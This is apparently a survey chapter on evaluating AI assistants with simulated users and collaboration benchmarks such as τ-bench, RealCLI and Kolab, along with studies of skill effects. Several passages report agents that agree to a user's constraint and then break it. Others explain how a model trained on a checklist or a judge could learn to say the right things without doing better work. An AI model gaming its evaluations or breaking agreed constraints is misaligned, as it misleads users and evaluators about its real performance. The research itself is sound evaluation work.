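Most of the methods described so far need people, which makes them slow and expensive to repeat. A *simulated user* is a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with the assistant under test. A developer can run thousands of these conversations overnight and repeat the test with the same simulated users after each change to the assistant. This is nearly as convenient as a fixed benchmark, and it includes the back-and-forth that a fixed benchmark leaves out. But it can predict how well an assistant works with people only if the simulated users ask, answer and judge much as people do.

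### How a simulated user works

A widely used example is τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer service agents. Its 165 tasks come from an online shop and an airline. Each simulated customer has four parts:

- **A goal.** In one task, the customer regrets buying a 500 ml water bottle and wants to exchange it for a 1,000 ml one.
- **Hidden facts.** The customer has a user ID and a postcode, and would accept a different material if the exact bottle is unavailable. The agent cannot see these instructions, so it has to ask.
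- **A rule for the next message.** A language model receives the instructions and the conversation so far, and writes what the customer says next.
- **A stopping rule.** The model ends the conversation when it considers the request settled.

The agent can look up and change orders in a database, and it has to follow the company's policies. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the one final state that τ-bench counts as correct. An agent that exchanged the wrong item, or also changed another order, fails the task even if the conversation was pleasant. If the customer needed information, such as the size of a refund, the program also checks that the agent's replies included it.

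### People in the simulator's place

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customer with real people. They recruited 451 people in the US, who received the same instructions and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2. Three people did each of the 165 tasks and then rated the agent. The researchers also had 31 language models play the same customers, and combined six comparisons with people into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100:

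index = (style + information + clarification + reaction to errors + outcomes + ratings) / 6

The first four scores compare behaviour, such as how often customers are polite or how much they reveal at once. Each averages several measures, which the researchers score with the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Dice score = 100 × 2 × (the smaller value) / (the sum of both values)

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o's Dice score for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48. Equal values would score 100. Because the score depends on the ratio between the values, a small difference in a rare behaviour can lower it sharply. On a subset of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5 mini never did, so its Dice score was 0 even though the rates differed by less than one percentage point.

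The outcomes score measures calibration, or how closely the agent's success rate with the simulator matches its success rate with people. The researchers sort tasks into five levels of difficulty, average the gaps between the two rates, and subtract the result from 100. The ratings score does the same with the average difference between the model's and people's ratings of the same conversations.

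The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. When Zhou and colleagues compared groups of people with one another in the same way, the people scored 92.7. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. OpenAI's models improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, but Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

The index is less useful to someone who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed. When Gemini 2.5 Flash played the customer, success rates differed from those with human customers by 8.6 points on average, hardly more than the 8.1 points between groups of people. Its index was 61.9 because it behaved so differently from people in other ways. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, but success rates with it were off by 11.9 points.

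### Customers who make it easy

The simulated customers were mostly too cooperative. In one task, the agent asked for a name and postcode, and the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the same question in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. It finished the task in 3 messages, while the person needed 8. Of GPT-4o's messages, 1.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. When the agent found the wrong reservation, the person repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to do.

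Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" for the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models acting as users, reaching up to 77.8%. An agent that is poor at asking for missing information will seem better than it is if the simulated users volunteer everything at the start.

The models also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 gave higher ratings than people did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. But it was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

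τ-bench's own scoring agreed poorly with people too. Participants judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench marked as failures. They could not compare the database with the expected result, so some may have believed an agent that had made a mistake. They also considered 33% of the conversations that passed to be failures or only partial successes. Some of these were probably correct refusals, which τ-bench counts as passes but which leave the customer without what they wanted.

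Similar differences appear outside customer service. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, compared 2,124 human conversations with 1,856 simulated ones about planning trips, recipes, gifts and learning a skill. The simulated users wrote almost five times as much per message. They gave only positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations. People did so in 25% and mostly gave no feedback. The people talked to a wider range of assistants, which may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain one this large.

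Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini behave more like a person on 50 tasks by telling it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. The share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%. Its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its success rates moved further from people's.

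### Errors in both directions

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator alone can change an agent's score. The study kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 shop tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded in 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anyone who changed simulators between two tests could mistake this 8.9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

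The researchers then recruited people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 of the tasks. To choose the tasks, they had GPT-4o play the customer five times on every task, then picked three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. By design, the simulated success rate on the 18 tasks was 50.0%. With participants in the US, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

The overall difference was small because larger errors partly cancelled out. Simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people in the US on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, but with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five in simulation.

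The first of these errors need not contradict the finding that simulated customers are too easy, because the researchers defined the hardest tasks by the simulator's failures. When the simulated success rate is zero, the human rate can only be equal or higher. Some of those tasks will also have failed all five times by chance. A task with a true success rate of 20% has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of failing every time, and would probably look easier if the researchers ran the simulation again. The same problem affects the tasks that always succeeded, where simulation can only match or overestimate the human rate.

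The result for moderately difficult tasks is harder to explain this way, because people could have done better or worse than 60%. If luck had distorted the simulated rate, a second run would more likely have raised it towards the 68% average for all the shop tasks than lowered it to 39%. This supports the "easy mode" finding, though the evidence comes from only three tasks.

Some of the underestimation may still be real. A model that plays the same customer five times may word the request similarly each time and run into the same problem, whereas different people ask in different ways, and some may find a wording that works. An evaluator could test this by choosing the hard tasks with one set of simulations and measuring success on them with another. Until then, the two studies are compatible, because simulated customers can make an agent look better on average and still make some tasks look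 impossible.

### When people misread their instructions

Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The customer caused 40.0% of the failures in the simulated conversations and 62.2% in the human ones. The human customers misunderstood things, gave ambiguous answers or did only part of what the instructions asked. A developer who relied on simulation would therefore work mostly on the agent's own mistakes and might not notice that the agent needs to handle confused customers better.

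Some of these human errors would not occur in a real shop. Participants had to remember from a page of instructions that they wanted a larger bottle and which materials they would accept. A real customer knows what they want, though they may change their mind or be unsure how to describe it. Both studies of τ-bench used role-play, so even their results with human participants are an imperfect guide to real customers.

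### Whose behaviour the simulator matches

Simulation was less accurate for some groups than for others. In the US, Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American English. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of the first group and 39.4% of the second. Averaged across difficulty levels, the gap between simulated and human success rates was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second.

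The researchers compared countries using only participants aged 18 to 34. The average gap was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English, 15.6 for Kenyans, 17.6 for Nigerians, and 18.9 for both Indians and speakers of African American English. The agent's success rate did not differ significantly between countries, so the evidence that it serves some groups better than others is stronger within the US.

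A single simulated score would have hidden the 11-point difference between the two US groups. The agent may have handled one dialect worse, but the groups may also have differed in ways the study did not measure.

The researchers gave the simulated customer a name and a city. An Indian identity brought the simulation 7.9 points closer to Indian participants, but a Kenyan identity moved it 8.6 points further from Kenyans. Telling the simulator to be less polite moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level. With three tasks per level, a few such moves can change the estimated gaps a lot, so small differences between groups deserve little weight.

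### Training a simulator on real conversations

Researchers can train a model on examples of human behaviour instead of describing that behaviour in a prompt. Chang and colleagues did this with the conversations they had collected for ChatBench, in which people answered exam questions with a chatbot's help. Their simulator receives a question and writes an opening message to the chatbot. After each reply, it submits an answer if the conversation has settled the question, and otherwise writes another message.

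The researchers trained GPT-4o on the conversations about 237 questions. They then had it hold ten new conversations with each chatbot about each of the remaining 159 questions, and compared its accuracy with people's. The table shows how closely accuracy on each question correlated with that of people using the same chatbot:

| Method of prediction | People with GPT-4o | People with Llama 3.1 8B |
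|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulated user predicted people's results less accurately than a test that gave the chatbot the full question. It made too few of the mistakes people make, so it was right every time on many questions that people often got wrong. Adding a simulated conversation therefore does not by itself make a test more realistic.

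Training raised the correlations by 0.22 and 0.26. The improvement over the chatbot's free-text score was substantial for GPT-4o but small for Llama. The trained simulator's accuracy on a question still differed from people's by 15 to 17 percentage points on average. Some of that difference is noise, because the researchers required as few as five human answers per question.

The simulator was tested on new questions, but with the same five subjects and the same two chatbots. An evaluator who wants to test a newly released assistant on different work needs a simulator that generalizes to both.

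### Do trained simulators carry over?

Researchers can train more general simulators on large collections of chats between people and AI systems. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants do much worse with these simulators than with ordinary models told to act as users. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the agent also succeeded less often with all four specialised simulators than with people, which the researchers attributed to the simulators' difficulty in following complex instructions. Lower success rates with trained simulators could therefore reflect more realistic behaviour or simulator errors, such as a simulated customer forgetting to mention the order.

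In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (October 2026) tried to fix this. They first trained a model on the user's side of real chats. Then they rewarded it for conveying the whole task and for writing messages that a second model, the detector, mistook for real ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because a simulator trained against a fixed detector soon learned a narrow trick that worked only on that detector.

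Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, talked to one assistant about 2,000 tasks taken from real chats. A conversation was valid if the simulator conveyed at least 80% of the task, ended the conversation itself, avoided basic faults such as copying out its instructions, and passed as human with at least one of three detectors. The table gives the results in per cent:

| Who played the user | Share of task conveyed | Passed as human | Valid conversations |
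|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt | 79.7 | 10.2 | 6.7 |
| UserLM-8B, an earlier trained simulator | 64.2 | 50.2 | 13.0 |
| SFTUser-14B, the best earlier simulator | 60.7 | 40.9 | 14.1 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0 | 71.8 | 46.2 |
| Real users | 96.0 | 100.0 | 80.2 |

UserLM-2.0 is a large improvement, and 100 valid conversations cost 11 cents, compared with $205 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But on tasks with seven separate requirements, only 12.6% of its conversations were valid, compared with 82% of real ones. Gul and colleagues did not test whether assistants succeed as often with UserLM-2.0 as with people. They used the same assistant, Qwen3.5-9B, for training and testing, and the tasks involved only chat, with no files or tools.

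Sounding human is also easier than behaving like a whole population of people. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models on almost 88,000 support chats from a telecoms company. Human judges rated the best model's conversations almost as realistic as real ones, but a classifier could tell the two apart with 97.7% accuracy. The model played both the customer and the support worker, so the classifier may have picked up faults on either side. When it judged single customer messages within real conversations, its accuracy fell to 77.9%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

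Some evidence suggests that simulators' *ratings* carry over to new tasks. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested trained simulators on 909 conversations in which people had used an assistant for maths tutoring or writing documents. The trained simulators' ratings correlated better with those people's ratings than prompted models' ratings did. However, the simulators rated existing conversations, so this does not show that they would have asked the same questions as the people.

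### Ranking agents on real projects

A simulator can differ from people in many ways and still rank assistants correctly, which may be all that a developer needs. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this in November with 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on projects such as websites, games and designs. Six simulators replaced the users and worked with nine agents. The researchers ranked the agents by how often the simulated users accepted or criticised their work, then compared this ranking with one based on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

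The simulator that ranked the agents most accurately, from a 2025 project called SimulatorArena, reached a Kendall correlation of 0.67. Kendall's measure counts the pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. Nine agents form 36 pairs, so without ties, 0.67 means that 30 pairs were in the right order and 6 were not. A simulator based on the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.44, or 10 pairs in the wrong order, although it resembled real users more closely in other respects. MIMESIS-9B, the only simulator in the test trained for the role, ranked the agents least accurately. It received only the agents' text, which may have made it hard to judge the files they produced.

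A simulated user can seem plausible and still spoil a comparison. In one case, the user wanted a name, logo, banner and description for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files, while another only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The researchers also planted ten faults in a simulator, such as approving broken work, pursuing a different goal or favouring one agent, to test whether existing measures of realism would detect them. The measures from three earlier projects each detected five or six of the ten. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none, which is understandable, since a simulated customer can have the wrong goal and still be as polite and brief as a person. None of the earlier measures detected favouritism, the fault that most directly distorts a ranking of agents. A new set of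 measures by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues detected all ten, but the same team had chosen the faults.

Training on real conversations clearly improves simulators on tasks like those in their training data. As of late 2026, there is only weak evidence that simulators can predict how well people will do with new assistants on new kinds of work.

### What to use simulation for, and what to check first

Simulated users are useful for finding faults. If an agent changes the wrong order or asks for the same postcode four times, the developer can fix the problem whether or not the simulated customer was realistic. Simulated users also suit repeated tests of the same product, where a sudden drop in scores after an update is worth investigating, and they can help narrow twenty candidate versions to the three or four worth trying with people. When comparing versions, the developer should use the same simulator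 for all of them, then repeat the comparison with a few different simulators, because a lead that disappears when another model plays the user is weak evidence of a better assistant.

Developers also use simulated users to train assistants, and an assistant may adapt too closely to the simulator it is trained with. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) therefore reserved a second simulator, trained on later chats with different assistants, for the final test. This can reveal the problem, but both simulators may share the same unrealistic habits.

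Evaluators need to have people do some of the same tasks before using simulation to claim that one assistant works better with people than another. Zhou and colleagues recommend a smaller set that covers each kind of work and includes easy and hard tasks, to see whether the ranking and the main conclusions hold. The participants should resemble the intended users, since results from one group may not apply to another. Evaluators who use some of the human conversations to improve the simulator should use different conversations for the check.

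A check with few human users can confirm only large differences between assistants. Suppose assistants succeed about 60% of the time, so single results have a standard deviation of 0.49. Under the power formula given earlier, 50 human conversations with each assistant would reliably detect a difference of about 27 points, while detecting a 10-point difference would take about 380 with each. Simulation can still save money by showing which comparisons are worth testing with that many people.

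Simulation cannot show how much an assistant helps people compared with working alone, though, because a language model answering by itself is a poor substitute for a person without help. The model has information that a novice lacks, and it spends none of the time a person would spend reading, waiting and checking.

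## Benchmarks that score the collaboration

Developers try hard to raise their models' benchmark scores, so some researchers want benchmarks to test people and AI systems together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call such a test a *centaur evaluation*. It needs a person, an interface through which the person and the AI system work together, and a rule for scoring the result.

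### The case for testing teams

The main argument is economic. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, Haupt argues that researchers who measure how well models do human tasks will improve them at those tasks rather than at working with people. Kulveit and colleagues add that technologies that complement workers tend to raise productivity and can raise wages, while those that replace workers can lower wages and increase inequality. They don't estimate how strongly benchmarks steer development, though, and companies would have commercial reasons to automate work whatever the benchmarks measured.

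The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes a team's performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the computing budget and L is the person's time in minutes. The team's gain over the person working alone is f(K, L) − f(0, L), its gain over the AI working alone is f(K, L) − f(K, 0), and synergy is the smaller of the two gains.

In a hypothetical example, assistant A scores 70 alone and 74 with ten minutes of a person's help, while assistant B scores 60 alone and 80 with the same help. A would rank higher on a fixed benchmark that tests assistants alone, but an employer whose staff have ten minutes per task should choose B.

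Benchmarks that penalise the use of human time can also favour replacing people. If assistant C scores 80 without any help, it matches B's result and saves ten minutes of human time. Team benchmarks can show where people are useful, but they do not guarantee that developers will build assistants that need people.

Kulveit and colleagues propose three groups of measures. The first covers the team's results, including quality, speed and reliability. The second covers effects on the person, such as learning, mental effort, appropriate reliance and a sense of control. The third covers the collaboration itself, such as how much communication it takes and how well the team recovers from misunderstandings. The weight of each measure would depend on the work. Ease of revision matters a lot for an assistant that drafts documents, while people's ability to catch errors matters more for a system they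 supervise.

They also propose three tiers of testing:

1. Tests of the AI alone, to screen for basic abilities.
2. Tests with simulated users, to compare designs quickly.
3. Tests with real people, for systems close to release.

### Objections to team benchmarks

Testing with people is slow and expensive. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that researchers share platforms, outsource recruitment as drug companies do, and save the third tier for the systems that need it. By the earlier power calculation, detecting a 10-point difference in success rates takes about 380 sessions with each of two assistants. If each session lasts an hour and participants are paid £12.50, their pay comes to £9,500, which is little for a company that trains leading models. The delay is harder to avoid than the expense. The second tier is meant to save time, but it depends on simulated users, who often behave unlike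 people. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and recommend simulation only for screening and early design work.

Human–computer interaction research already has tested ways of measuring trust and mental effort, but they rely on questionnaires or trained observers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these methods would not work for a public ranking with hundreds of remote, often anonymous submissions. Researchers would need proxies from usage logs, and would have to show that each proxy measures what they claim. Kulveit and colleagues expect strong team benchmarks to create an incentive for better methods. This is partly circular, because a benchmark that relies on unproven proxies is not yet a strong one. The team's results are much easier to measure, since a program can test, for example, whether a bug is fixed.

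A more basic objection is that models will soon do most work alone, so only their performance alone matters. Kulveit and colleagues would keep tests of AI alone, but they point out that driverless cars, which must be safe by themselves, also share the road with human drivers and have human operators monitoring them. They also cite Anthropic's finding that 52% of tasks done with Claude in 2026 supported people's work rather than automating it, up from 47% in 2025. This is a good reason to test teams now. The objection still holds for tasks that don't need a person and that go worse when one is involved, so team benchmarks should also test the AI alone. The first benchmark that Kulveit and colleagues propose would do this by comparing people alone, AI alone, people working with AI in real time, and people who hand over a task and return later, all on real software problems.

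People also disagree about what good collaboration is. Kulveit and colleagues suggest defining it through observable behaviour, such as how often errors are caught, and combining this with questionnaires and task results. That works only if the chosen behaviour matters to users, and few benchmarks have tested whether it does.

### Four attempts

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that work with a person to agents that work alone. Two benchmarks followed in October 2026. *REALCLI* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same tasks both with complete instructions and with a simulated user who reveals the instructions gradually. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded professionals using AI in their own work. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) had people solve puzzles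 with GPT-4.1 to see whether the two developed a shared understanding.

| Benchmark | Who plays the human | What it scores | Evidence from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Gym | GPT-4o or real users | Finished work, balance of initiative, satisfaction | 150 sessions with 99 people |
| RealCLI | GLM-5.3, following a script | Task success and a checklist of behaviour | No comparison with real users reported |
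| Kolab | 50 professionals, on video | Models' predictions of what the professionals did and how they rated the work | People's actions and ratings are the answer key |
| Common-ground puzzle | 40 online participants | Solved puzzles, words used, questions and corrections | Every session involved a person |

InteractiveWorld, which had a simulated person follow an assistant's instructions, belongs to the same family but scores only the result.

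### What a person adds to an agent

In Collaborative Gym, a person and an AI agent work together to plan a trip, write the related-work section of a research paper or analyse a table of data. They share a workspace, and either can edit it or send a message at any time. In the simulated version, GPT-4o plays the person and has information that the agent lacks.

The simulated results make collaboration look better than it was, because Shao and colleagues scored quality only for work finished within 30 steps. When GPT-4o was also the agent, its travel plans scored 0.667 out of 1 with the best collaborative design and 0.591 when it worked alone. But it finished only 73.5% of plans with the simulated person, compared with 87.3% alone. If unfinished plans count as zero, the average is 0.49 with collaboration and 0.52 alone. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, collaboration still scores higher,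 at 0.64 compared with 0.57.

Real people finished every task. They preferred the result they produced with an agent to that of an agent working alone in 86% of cases for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related-work sections. Part of the difference probably comes from what people told the collaborating agent as they worked, which is a real benefit of collaboration, since the agent working alone had only the initial request. People may also favour work they helped to produce. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so these figures measure what a person adds to an agent but not how much the person gained.

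### An architect's floor plan, from request to score

The professionals in Kolab came from 40 occupations and mostly used Claude. Hayati and colleagues recorded 115 hours of their work, including what they did outside the chat. One architect's session shows how a collaboration can go wrong and how the benchmark scores it:

1. After 24 minutes, the architect uploads the plan of an existing building shell and asks for a complete room layout.
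2. By minute 56, Claude has delivered a floor plan with dimensions.
3. The architect spends about 14 minutes rebuilding the walls in Revit, a design program. The general arrangement of the rooms is fine, but the way people would move through the lobby and storage area is not.
4. Annotators label the architect's response "modify". The other possible labels are "adopt" and "reject".
5. A model under test watches the recording from the architect's request until Claude finishes, then predicts the label. Only "modify" is correct.

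Claude could not see the repairs in Revit, so someone reading only the chat might think the layout had worked. If Claude had predicted the problem, it could have asked about the lobby before finishing the plan.

However, Kolab does not score Claude on the layout. It scores other models on how well they predict the architect's response, and a model could do this well without being able to draw a better floor plan.

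The professionals adopted 65.9% of the AI outputs, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%, so a model that always predicts "adopt" would be right about two thirds of the time. To avoid rewarding this, Hayati and colleagues calculate an F1 score for each label, which combines the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and then average the three scores. Always predicting "adopt" gives F1 scores of 0.794, 0 and 0, for an average of 0.265. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49 and GPT-6 Astra 0.51, though GPT-6 Astra's score covers only about half of the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted "adopt" for 52% of the outputs that people had modified and 71% of those they had rejected.

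### Agreeing to a constraint and then breaking it

RealCLI scores the agent that does the work. Its 101 tasks, such as cleaning data or building a website, all use the command line, where the agent types instructions to the computer. In the interactive version, the script divides the task information into about 16 pieces and adds six situations that test how the agent behaves. For example, the agent should still respect a constraint the user mentioned much earlier, and it should not treat approval of one dangerous operation as permission for others.

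Agents were much better at following the latest request than at remembering earlier ones. They passed 98.8% of the tests with successive changes, but only 54.4% of those about keeping an earlier constraint and 29.3% of those about conflicting instructions. When an agent failed to keep a constraint, the finished work violated it in 91.3% of cases. The agent had passed every communication check in 53.3% of those cases that included such checks, which shows that an agent can discuss a constraint properly and then deliver work that breaks it.

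Poelitz and colleagues saw a similar failure with a real person. A participant told GPT-4.1 where to put a cream-coloured puzzle piece, then had to ask it to rotate the piece by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, GPT-4.1 placed the same piece the wrong way round again, and the participant had to repeat the correction.

RealCLI turns such failures into a score in four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.8 judges each situation from the conversation and the state of the computer. The agent passes only if it meets every applicable item on a checklist.
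2. For each kind of situation, the agent gets 1 if it passes in at least 75% of the tasks where the situation arises, and 0 otherwise.
3. Averages of these results give five scores, for understandability, steerability, observation and recovery, trust calibration, and safety.
4. The average of the five is the collaboration score. Multiplying it by the share of tasks solved gives the joint score.

Liu and colleagues tested 11 models in three agent programs (software that lets a model run commands), for a total of 33 configurations. Claude Opus 5 in Terminus-2 had the highest joint score, 37.6%, which is the product of the share of interactive tasks it solved (62.4%) and its collaboration score (60.2%).

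The 75% cut-off can turn small differences in performance into large differences in collaboration score. Each kind of situation occurs in about 12 tasks on average. An agent that passed each kind in 8 of its 12 tasks would score 0%, while one that passed each kind in 9 of 12 would score 100%. This may partly explain why DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a collaboration score of 53.5% in Claude Code but 14.6% in Terminus-2, although it solved a similar share of the tasks in both.

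### Do task results and collaboration diverge?

Liu and colleagues conclude that "task effectiveness diverges sharply from collaboration quality". They found that 91.0% of successful interactive runs failed in at least one collaboration situation. This figure is not evidence of divergence, because each task has six such situations. An agent that handled each one correctly two thirds of the time, with independent failures, would fail at least one in 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%, of runs. The low joint scores are not evidence of divergence either, because they multiply the success rate by a collaboration score, and any collaboration score below 100% lowers the result.

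Models that solved more tasks usually had higher collaboration scores. In the results that Liu and colleagues published, the correlation across the 11 models between interactive task success and the collaboration score is roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the agent program. But models with similar success rates can have very different collaboration scores. In Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 45.5% of the interactive tasks and DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 47.5%, but their collaboration scores were 14.7% and 41.7%.

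Users also need to know whether a better collaborator gets more done when they are involved. In Claude Code, agents solved 46.8% of tasks with the simulated user and 47.4% with complete instructions from the start, so on average the user made almost no difference. Models with higher collaboration scores tended to gain more from the user's involvement, or lose less. The correlation was at least 0.7 in Codex but only about 0.3 in the other two programs, Claude Code and Terminus-2, and a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance with 11 models. This is some evidence that the score predicts how well an agent copes with instructions that arrive gradually, but it does not show whether real users would save time or produce better work.

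Collaborative Gym scores how evenly a person and an agent share the initiative, from 0 when only one of them takes the lead to 1 when both do so equally often. In the studies with people, initiative was most balanced in travel planning, at 0.88, but people were most satisfied with data analysis, where it was 0.74 and the agent did most of the work. Three kinds of task are too few to show a pattern, but it isn't obvious that users want an equal partnership.

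The evidence on working in parallel is also mixed. Hayati and colleagues found slightly lower satisfaction when people worked in parallel with the AI more (a correlation of −0.24). In Collaborative Gym, 70% of professionals preferred a version that let them work in parallel to one that made them take turns. The second result is better evidence about the interface because the same people tried both versions with the same agent, whereas people in Kolab may have worked in parallel more often when their problems were harder.

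The puzzle experiment shows that short conversations can be a misleading sign of understanding. One partner saw a pattern of four pieces and described it to the other, who chose the pieces from a set of 24. In earlier studies, pairs of people needed fewer words with practice as they agreed on names for the pieces. When people paired with GPT-4.1 gave the instructions and could see its board, they also used fewer words over time, but the pairs did not solve more puzzles. When the instructing partner could not see the board, the pairs made more mistakes, yet they asked fewer questions and made fewer corrections. Poelitz and colleagues had no group of human pairs, so some of the contrast with earlier studies may come from the chat interface. GPT-4.1 is also an old model.

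Some of RealCLI's checks cover harm that any user would care about, such as overwritten data, exposed passwords or a broken constraint. Others cover behaviour that the designers value but users may not, such as adjusting technical explanations to the user's expertise. To find out which checks matter, researchers could randomly assign people to assistants with similar success rates but different collaboration scores, then compare the quality of the work and the time it took. None of the four benchmarks includes such an experiment.

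### Training an assistant to score well

If developers start competing on collaboration scores, they will train their models to raise them, which can help users. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes CollabLLM, a project that retrained a small Llama model to account for how each reply affects the rest of the conversation. For each possible reply, a simulated user continued the conversation several times, and the reply's reward was the average score of those continuations. The score combined the quality of the result, the length of the conversation and a language model's rating of how interactive the assistant was. Suppose an immediate answer leads to scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, because it matches what the user wants in only one continuation, while a clarifying question leads to 0.7 each time. The question's average reward is 0.7, compared with 0.5 for the answer, so the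 model learns to ask the question first.

CollabLLM also reports a randomised trial in which 201 people wrote documents with an assistant. Those using the retrained model worked more efficiently and rated both their documents and the experience higher than those using the original model. People found the original model repetitive and inefficient when it was simply instructed to ask clarifying questions. A benchmark that rewarded questions whether or not they helped could easily have favoured that version.

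Training a model on RealCLI's checklist could produce the same kind of assistant. The simulated user loses nothing by answering questions, so an agent might improve its safety score without penalty by asking for permission before every command. A real user would soon get tired of the requests and might approve them all without reading them. A few checks discourage unnecessary communication, such as a long plan for a trivial task, but the score does not include the user's time.

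A model could also learn to say the right things without doing better work. About two thirds of RealCLI's 1,658 checklist items depend only on the record of the interaction, and agents can already discuss constraints well while breaking them. Because Claude Opus 4.8 is the judge, a developer might also train a model to suit that judge's preferences. Liu and colleagues had the judge check the simulated user as well, and it found no harmful departures from the script in 98.0% of the runs it checked. This check doesn't show whether real users would agree with the scores.

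One remedy is to count the user's effort. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations* describes another study that did this by tracking how much a travel plan improved as a simulated user took more turns and read more text. With some models, the plan stopped improving even though the user kept working. Developers could use such a measure in training, then test the assistant with people whose time and results weren't used in the training score.

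## Experiments on lasting effects on skills and code

An experiment that ends with the session measures the finished work, but not what the person learned or how hard the work will be to change later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, for example, students who used the agent finished their game sooner but understood less of its code. To measure lasting effects, researchers can test people again without the assistant, or see how easily someone else can build on the finished work.

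### Losing a skill or never gaining it

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a *skilling effect*, which compares people who have used AI repeatedly with what they would have achieved if they had never had it:

skilling effect = unaided performance after using AI − unaided performance without ever having had AI

People can improve and still show a negative effect. Suppose two groups start at 50% on a test. A month later, the group that had AI scores 60% without help, and the group that never had it scores 70%. The skilling effect is −10 points. Researchers need a test at the start to tell whether people lost skill or gained it more slowly.

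*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) had people solve logic puzzles alone, then with or without access to AI, then alone again. From the first solo round to the second, the average reward rate rose by 1.95 for people who never had AI and by 1.32 for people who could use it cheaply. The evidence for a real difference is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test). People also did better while using AI than afterwards, so their scores with AI overestimated what they could do alone.

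The timing and content of the final test also matter. A *delayed test* comes days or weeks later, when people have had time to forget. A *transfer test* uses new problems, so people cannot pass it by remembering earlier answers.

### Consultants doing data science

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report a randomised trial at Boston Consulting Group. In spring 2024, 573 consultants began the experiment and 487 finished it. One group received ChatGPT with GPT-4 and training in how to use it. The control group learned to use Google and programming websites. Each person then had 90 minutes for each of two data science tasks, which the researchers had designed so that ChatGPT could not solve them by itself.

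The table, from an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, gives scores in points above or below the average of BCG data scientists working without AI:

| Task | Control group | With ChatGPT | Gain (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 (42 to 56) |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 (15 to 25) |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 (9 to 25) |

The consultants with ChatGPT still scored lower than the data scientists on all three tasks, though the difference in coding could be due to chance. They finished the coding task about 9 minutes sooner and the prediction task about 14 minutes sooner.

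Everyone then answered five technical questions without ChatGPT. The differences between the groups ranged from 7.5 points in the control group's favour to 4.9 points in the ChatGPT group's favour, and averaged nearly zero. None was significant at the 5% level.

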